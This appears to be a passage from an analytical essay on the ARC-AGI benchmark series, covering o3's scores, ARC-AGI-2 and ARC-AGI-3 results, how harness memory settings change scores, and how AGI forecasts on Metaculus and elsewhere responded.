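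That is a reason to prepare early, but it does not show that puzzle scores are linked to dangerous abilities, and more direct tests of those abilities exist. Bengio, Clare and colleagues report that several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because their own tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. An ARC score could not have settled that question. Mowshowitz also did not rely on ARC when he judged o3 relatively likely to be unsafe by default. He was responding to another writer's concern that o3 would make open-ended plans and understand its own situation.

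The economist Robin Hanson and Mowshowitz similarly disagreed about what the score implied about the distance to AGI. Hanson, whom Mowshowitz quotes, said that AI had already reached human level on dozens of such measures and might do so on dozens more before AGI. Mowshowitz replied that few of the remaining tests were like ARC, which Chollet had designed to be hard without general intelligence. The strength of this reply depends on how well that design worked. *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025) examines whether o3's success is evidence of intelligence or whether ARC-AGI is of limited use for measuring it.

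In *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell raised a related worry. She suggested calling the 2024 results "the bitter lesson of ARC", after Rich Sutton's essay arguing that the best route to general AI is large amounts of data and computing. ARC was supposed to reward systems that need little of either, yet the successful entries created extra training examples and generated many candidate answers. This is a good objection to treating the scores as a measure of intelligence in Chollet's sense. It is less reassuring about risk, because a system could still do dangerous things by brute force.

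### The check from ARC-AGI-2

On January 6, 2025, Chollet played down the significance of passing his first test, ARC-AGI-1, writing on Bluesky that it was the simplest possible test of fluid intelligence. He wrote that failing it showed a near-total inability to adapt to unfamiliar problems, while passing it showed that a system had "non-zero fluid intelligence" but did little to show how much it had or how close it was to a human.

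This was consistent with what he had told Patel about ARC and AGI. But he had praised the benchmark's importance only a month earlier, and he stressed its simplicity only after a model had done well on it. The effective altruist who had made a huge update accepted his description but concluded that if models had gone from no fluid intelligence to some, that was a very significant milestone, and the next question was how easily they could gain more.

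ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-2 on March 24, 2025. *ARC-AGI-2 overview with Francois Chollet* (2025) notes that a high score would not show that a system was AGI. The new puzzles more often require the solver to work out what a symbol stands for or to apply several rules together. ARC Prize also tested people on them, mostly at a venue in San Diego, according to *ARC-AGI-2* (2025). Every task was solved by at least two people within two attempts, and the average score was 60%.

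Some people had treated Chollet's December forecast that o3 would score below 30% on ARC-AGI-2 as an actual test result. Mowshowitz quotes one who wrote, three months before the test came out, that o3 "scores 30%" on it and had therefore not improved at fluid reasoning at all.

The actual score was much lower. ARC Prize reported in April that the released o3 scored 1.9% at low reasoning effort and 2.9% at medium, which is three or four of the 120 semi-private tasks. At high effort it answered only 15 tasks and got about one right. Chollet also forecast that a smart person would score over 95%. The human result of 60% is an average over all testers, so it does not test that forecast.

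His forecast was also about o3-preview, which had been trained on ARC puzzles and used more computing power than the released o3. The earlier model might well have done better on ARC-AGI-2, but even ten times the released model's score would have been below 30%. A fairer comparison is between the released o3's scores at medium effort, which fell from 53% on ARC-AGI-1 to 2.9% on ARC-AGI-2. Whatever it had learned, from the first set of puzzles or elsewhere, was of little help with harder puzzles in the same format.

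The economist Tyler Cowen had declared that o3 was AGI, and the new score was strong evidence against that. One critic of short timelines also argued that models so far below people had no realistic prospect of reaching AGI within five years, but a low score alone cannot show that. Language models had barely improved on ARC-AGI-1 for four years before o3, as ARC Prize had pointed out in December, and a forecast of four more slow years based on that record would have been badly wrong.

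Despite the result, Chollet cut his own estimate of the time to AGI in August 2025 from about ten years to about five. He had earlier complained to Patel that researchers had spent years on the wrong approach. In The Decoder's *Francois Chollet on the end of scaling*, he points out that GPT-4.5, a far larger model than its predecessors, still scored only about 10% on ARC, and he describes 2024 as the pivotal year in which researchers turned to models that adapt while working on a problem. If he believed that this was a better approach, he could expect AGI sooner even though the first models to use it solved almost none of his new puzzles.

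## The scores of 2026 and what forecasters made of them

AI systems went from solving almost none of ARC-AGI-2 to solving nearly all of it in about 20 months. The released version of o3 scored about 3% in April 2025, compared with an average of 60% for the people ARC Prize tested. IntuitionLabs reports that by December 5, ARC Prize had verified a score of 54% for the startup Poetiq, whose software has a commercial model refine its answers repeatedly. Later that month, Poetiq used OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to score 75% on the public tasks for under $8 each, according to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025).

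Scores in the prize contest lagged because entries must run offline and cheaply. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* puts the limit at $50 of computing for 120 tasks, about 42 cents each. Two NVIDIA researchers won in 2025 with 24.03%, using a four-billion-parameter model trained on hundreds of thousands of artificial puzzles. The next winner, Yi-Chia Chen, scored 91.25%. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that three other teams passed 85% in the results of December 4, 2026.

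Ord's complaint about the cost of o3's score therefore hardly applies to this one. But a model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the contest's public leaderboard, more than the 2025 winner. Nobody would call such a small model generally intelligent, so specialised methods can solve about a third of the test, much as brute-force search could solve half of ARC-AGI-1.

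### Forecasts of the ARC-AGI-2 results

Good Judgment Open's *What will be the level of accuracy achieved* (2025) asked forecasters for the winning score in the 2025 contest. The final crowd forecast gave a 54% probability to the correct band of 20–30%, 28% to the band above it and 13% to 15–20%. That is a good result, but only 17 people took part. The final forecast also needed little foresight, because the question closed the day after the contest did and Kaggle, which hosts the contest, shows a running leaderboard.

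The 2026 prize was harder to predict. In June, Manifold's *Will the ARC AGI Grand Prize be claimed before January 2027* stood at 45%. An automated trader had earlier put the chance at 12%. Its reasons were that the best offline system was 61 points short of 85%, that commercial models had reached only about 77%, and that ARC Prize was unlikely to have announced ARC-AGI-3 if it expected anyone to win the ARC-AGI-2 prize. The 61-point gap came from the previous November's results, and the trader's reasoning left out how fast it was closing. Commercial systems had gained about 50 points between April and December 2025. EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) describes Chen's award as the first ARC-AGI Grand Prize, and the award appears to meet the market's conditions for YES.

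Forecasters on Metaculus were much more confident about a related question, the highest score by any system before 2027. In the second half of 2026 their median was 96.5%, and the middle half of their forecast ran from 94.4% to 98.3%. The two forecasts are consistent if most of the doubt on Manifold was about the contest's limits on cost and commercial models, rather than about whether AI could do the puzzles.

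### How ARC-AGI-3 scores a player

ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026. At each step, the player receives a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and a set of permitted actions, according to *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026). There are no worked examples, so the player has to take actions to find out what the objects are, how they behave and what counts as winning.

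The score depends on how many actions this takes. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the organisers tested about 500 members of the public. Their baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. A system scores 100% if it completes every level of every game in no more actions than the baseline, and less if it fails levels or needs more actions. Counting actions measures how much experience a system needs, which is central to Chollet's definition of intelligence. Thinking between actions does not lower the score, so the test does not measure how much computing power a system uses.

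The baseline leaves out people who failed a level, so a typical person scores well below 100%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official game logs that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

The best model score on ARC-AGI-3 at launch was 0.51%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports 0.43% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. In July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol set a record with 7.8%. A commentator wondered in The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* whether the low scores would seem unimportant once models had better memory.

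### What a model remembers between moves

Memory did turn out to be a large part of the problem. A model plays through a harness, the software that sends it each grid and decides how much of its earlier work it can see. As OpenAI describes it, the official harness worked like this in July:

1. The harness sends the model the current grid as text, with a record of past moves.
2. The model reasons privately, chooses an action and writes a brief note.
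3. The harness keeps the action and the note but discards the reasoning.
4. Once the conversation exceeds 175,000 characters, the harness also deletes the oldest messages.

Suppose a model works out that touching a blue square opens a door, but writes only "moved left" in its note. On the next move it can see the note but not the conclusion, which it has to work out again. Later the harness deletes the note as well.

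OpenAI changed steps 3 and 4. It let the model keep its private reasoning from one move to the next, and it replaced deletion with "compaction", which summarizes older material. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as much text. OpenAI argued that the low scores were largely due to lost memory. It trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning in view and runs them that way in its products, so the official harness tested Sol under conditions that most of its users would never encounter.

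ARC Prize wanted a common harness so that it could compare models from different companies on the same terms. It pointed out that its harness provides all the information needed to solve each game and lets the model decide what to write down. It thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions.

Chollet partly accepted OpenAI's argument. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* quotes his reply that general settings available to every customer are acceptable, but a harness built for the benchmark is not. He saw "a potential parity issue" if companies use different settings, but could accept it if they report the settings and the cost. The headline claim that Sol beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, by 38.3% to 30.2%, was doubtful because the two scores probably came from different sets of games. OpenAI's figure was for the public games, on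 which Sol did better anyway. The 30.2% was probably for the semi-private games, since it was about four times Sol's record on them.

ARC Prize now reports scores on two harnesses. On the standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it saves. The other, the provider adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and compacts long conversations.

| Model | Results published | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
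|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.8% | not reported |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December 2026 | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December 2026 | 81.2% | not reported |

On the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol scored 7.8%. Many reports instead compare Sol's score with Astra's 99.9%, which Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, points out came from a different harness. The fair comparison still shows an eightfold rise in about two months, so a good deal of the improvement came from the new model.

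Astra benefited from the adapter even with its reasoning effort set to none, scoring 96.7%. A model in that setting should have little private reasoning to preserve, so most of the benefit there probably came from a fuller record of the game.

Sol's scores on the public games show the effect of the setup most clearly. It scored 13.3% with the official harness, 38.3% with OpenAI's two settings and 95.35% with Schema, a harness built by Zeng and colleagues. Schema has the model write the rules of each game as a program, check the program against what has happened so far, and use it to plan moves. The 95.35% includes second attempts at games that went badly, with the better score kept, and Chollet's rule would probably exclude Schema as too specialised. Even so, a model with an official score of 7.8% already had most of the ability needed to play these games well.

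By the time of that score, according to OpenAI, Sol had already solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing open problem in mathematics. Anyone who took 7.8% as a measure of how well Sol could reason about unfamiliar problems would have badly underestimated it. The score did reflect a real weakness, because a model that writes poor notes will struggle in any job where it can rely only on them. But software can make up for much of that weakness, and forecasters have to expect that someone will write that software.

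Forecasting questions about ARC-AGI-3 therefore need to specify the harness. A question about when a model would score 85% would have resolved in September with the provider adapter, but would still have been open after the December results on the standard harness.

ARC Prize was also wrong before the launch, when it predicted that even models able to finish the games would need many more actions than people. With the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

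### Whether the scores moved AGI forecasts

The longest public record of AGI forecasts comes from Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), which now has about 1,900 forecasters. This is how its median has moved:

| Date of reading | Median date for AGI | ARC scores around that time |
|---|---|---|
| December 22, 2024 | January 1, 2032 | ARC-AGI-1: 87.5%, announced two days earlier |
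| February 22, 2025 | April 4, 2030 | No new test yet |
| October 30, 2025 | June 2033 | ARC-AGI-2: 24% in the contest |
| March 15, 2026 | September 2032 | ARC-AGI-2: 75% on public tasks |
| Between late July and late October 2026 | November 8, 2030 | ARC-AGI-3: 7.8% in July, 62.7% or 99.9% in September |
| December 6, 2026 | April 15, 2030 | ARC-AGI-3: 81.2% standard, 100% with adapter |

The first Metaculus reading came so soon after o3 that many forecasters had probably not revised their estimates yet. By February 2025 the median had moved 21 months earlier, as one would expect if o3 had impressed them. But they were also reacting to o3's other results and to two more months of news.

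Over the next eight months the median moved later by more than three years, while the best ARC-AGI-2 scores were rising. The scores don't help much in explaining this, because they could explain a move in either direction: forecasters might have responded to the rise or to how low the scores still were. The median for Anthony's *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), a Metaculus question with easier criteria, also moved later, from December 11, 2026 around the time of o3 to October 17, 2027 by October 2025.

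The latest median date for general AI is within two weeks of the February 2025 median, but the time remaining has shrunk from about five years to a little over three, so forecasters have not gone back to their old view. Between the two forecasts, AI systems beat ARC-AGI-2 and, with the adapter, ARC-AGI-3.

A high ARC score would not be enough to resolve the Metaculus question on AGI. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* reproduces some of the resolution criteria. A single system has to pass a two-hour conversation test with judges trying to expose it, control a robot well enough to assemble a model car, and average at least 90% on a broad set of exam questions. A forecaster could expect AI to solve ARC-AGI-3 within months and still give a late date because of the robotics requirement.

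Metaculus's page for the question lists factors that might change the forecast. One is AI showing that it can apply its training to unfamiliar situations, which is close to what ARC is meant to measure, but the page doesn't mention any ARC score. It does mention the *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 10, 2026 by the AI Futures Project, the group that wrote the *AI 2027* scenario. In the update, the group's forecasters said that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would likely arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. Their main evidence was an estimate of how much AI was already speeding up research at one laboratory, which bears more directly on their forecast than any puzzle score could.

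Epoch AI reviewed the forecasts that 421 people had made for AI progress in 2025, in a similar survey that also left ARC out. The survey used five benchmarks related to AI research: SWE-bench Verified, FrontierMath, RE-Bench (machine learning problems), Cybench (cybersecurity) and OSWorld (computer use). The median forecasts were mostly close to the actual scores. For FrontierMath, the median forecast was 40% and the actual score was 40.7%. Respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted the scores about as well as those who expected it later. People can evidently agree on how fast scores will rise and still disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive, because they interpret the scores differently.

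Chollet's own estimate barely moved as the scores rose. In August 2025 he said AGI was five years away, and in March 2026, on the Lightcone podcast episode *How François Chollet Is Building A New Path To AGI* (2026), he expected it around 2030, at about the time of ARC-AGI-6 or ARC-AGI-7. If ARC Prize keeps releasing about one test a year, ARC-AGI-7 will arrive in 2030. His estimate therefore already assumed that AI would beat several more tests, and beating ARC-AGI-3 would change it only if that happened sooner than he expected. He also reviewed ARC Prize's September article on Astra, which called the model a "step-function change" but did not claim it was AGI.

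### ARC-AGI-4 and the moving goalposts

Faisal reports that ARC Prize plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027. It will test what the organisers call the "invention gap", using tasks that require coming up with a new idea rather than applying a known one.

ARC Prize has a fair answer to the objection a sceptic might make, that it moves the goalposts for AGI by announcing a harder test whenever AI passes one. It said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score would not prove AGI, and the series is meant to measure whatever gap remains between AI and people. Chollet also has not changed his 2024 standard for AGI, which is that no tasks remain that are easy for people and hard for AI.

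The sceptic is right, however, that designers who look for tasks that current models fail will produce tests on which those models score badly. A low score at launch is therefore weak evidence about how far away AGI is.

How long each test lasts is more informative. ARC-AGI-1 lasted five years before o3. A system beat the human average on ARC-AGI-2's public tasks after nine months, and Astra reached 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 with the adapter in under six. These milestones are not equivalent, and companies have more reason to prepare for ARC tests now than they did in 2019. Still, the trend suggests that the gaps these tests measure are becoming harder to find or quicker to close.

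ARC-AGI-4 may also be a different kind of test. Earlier versions were persuasive because people could solve the tasks without training. Most people rarely come up with a new idea on demand, so a low score will not show that AI lacks an ability people have unless ordinary testers can do the new tasks.

The organisers will also need to explain why recent mathematics does not already count as invention. They cite the mathematician Levent Alpöge's proof, produced with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. They think it shows that AI can work exhaustively through an open problem once someone has formalised it. If invention means finding the problem or concept in the first place, ARC-AGI-4 will need a way to score that, which is much harder than checking a grid or counting moves.
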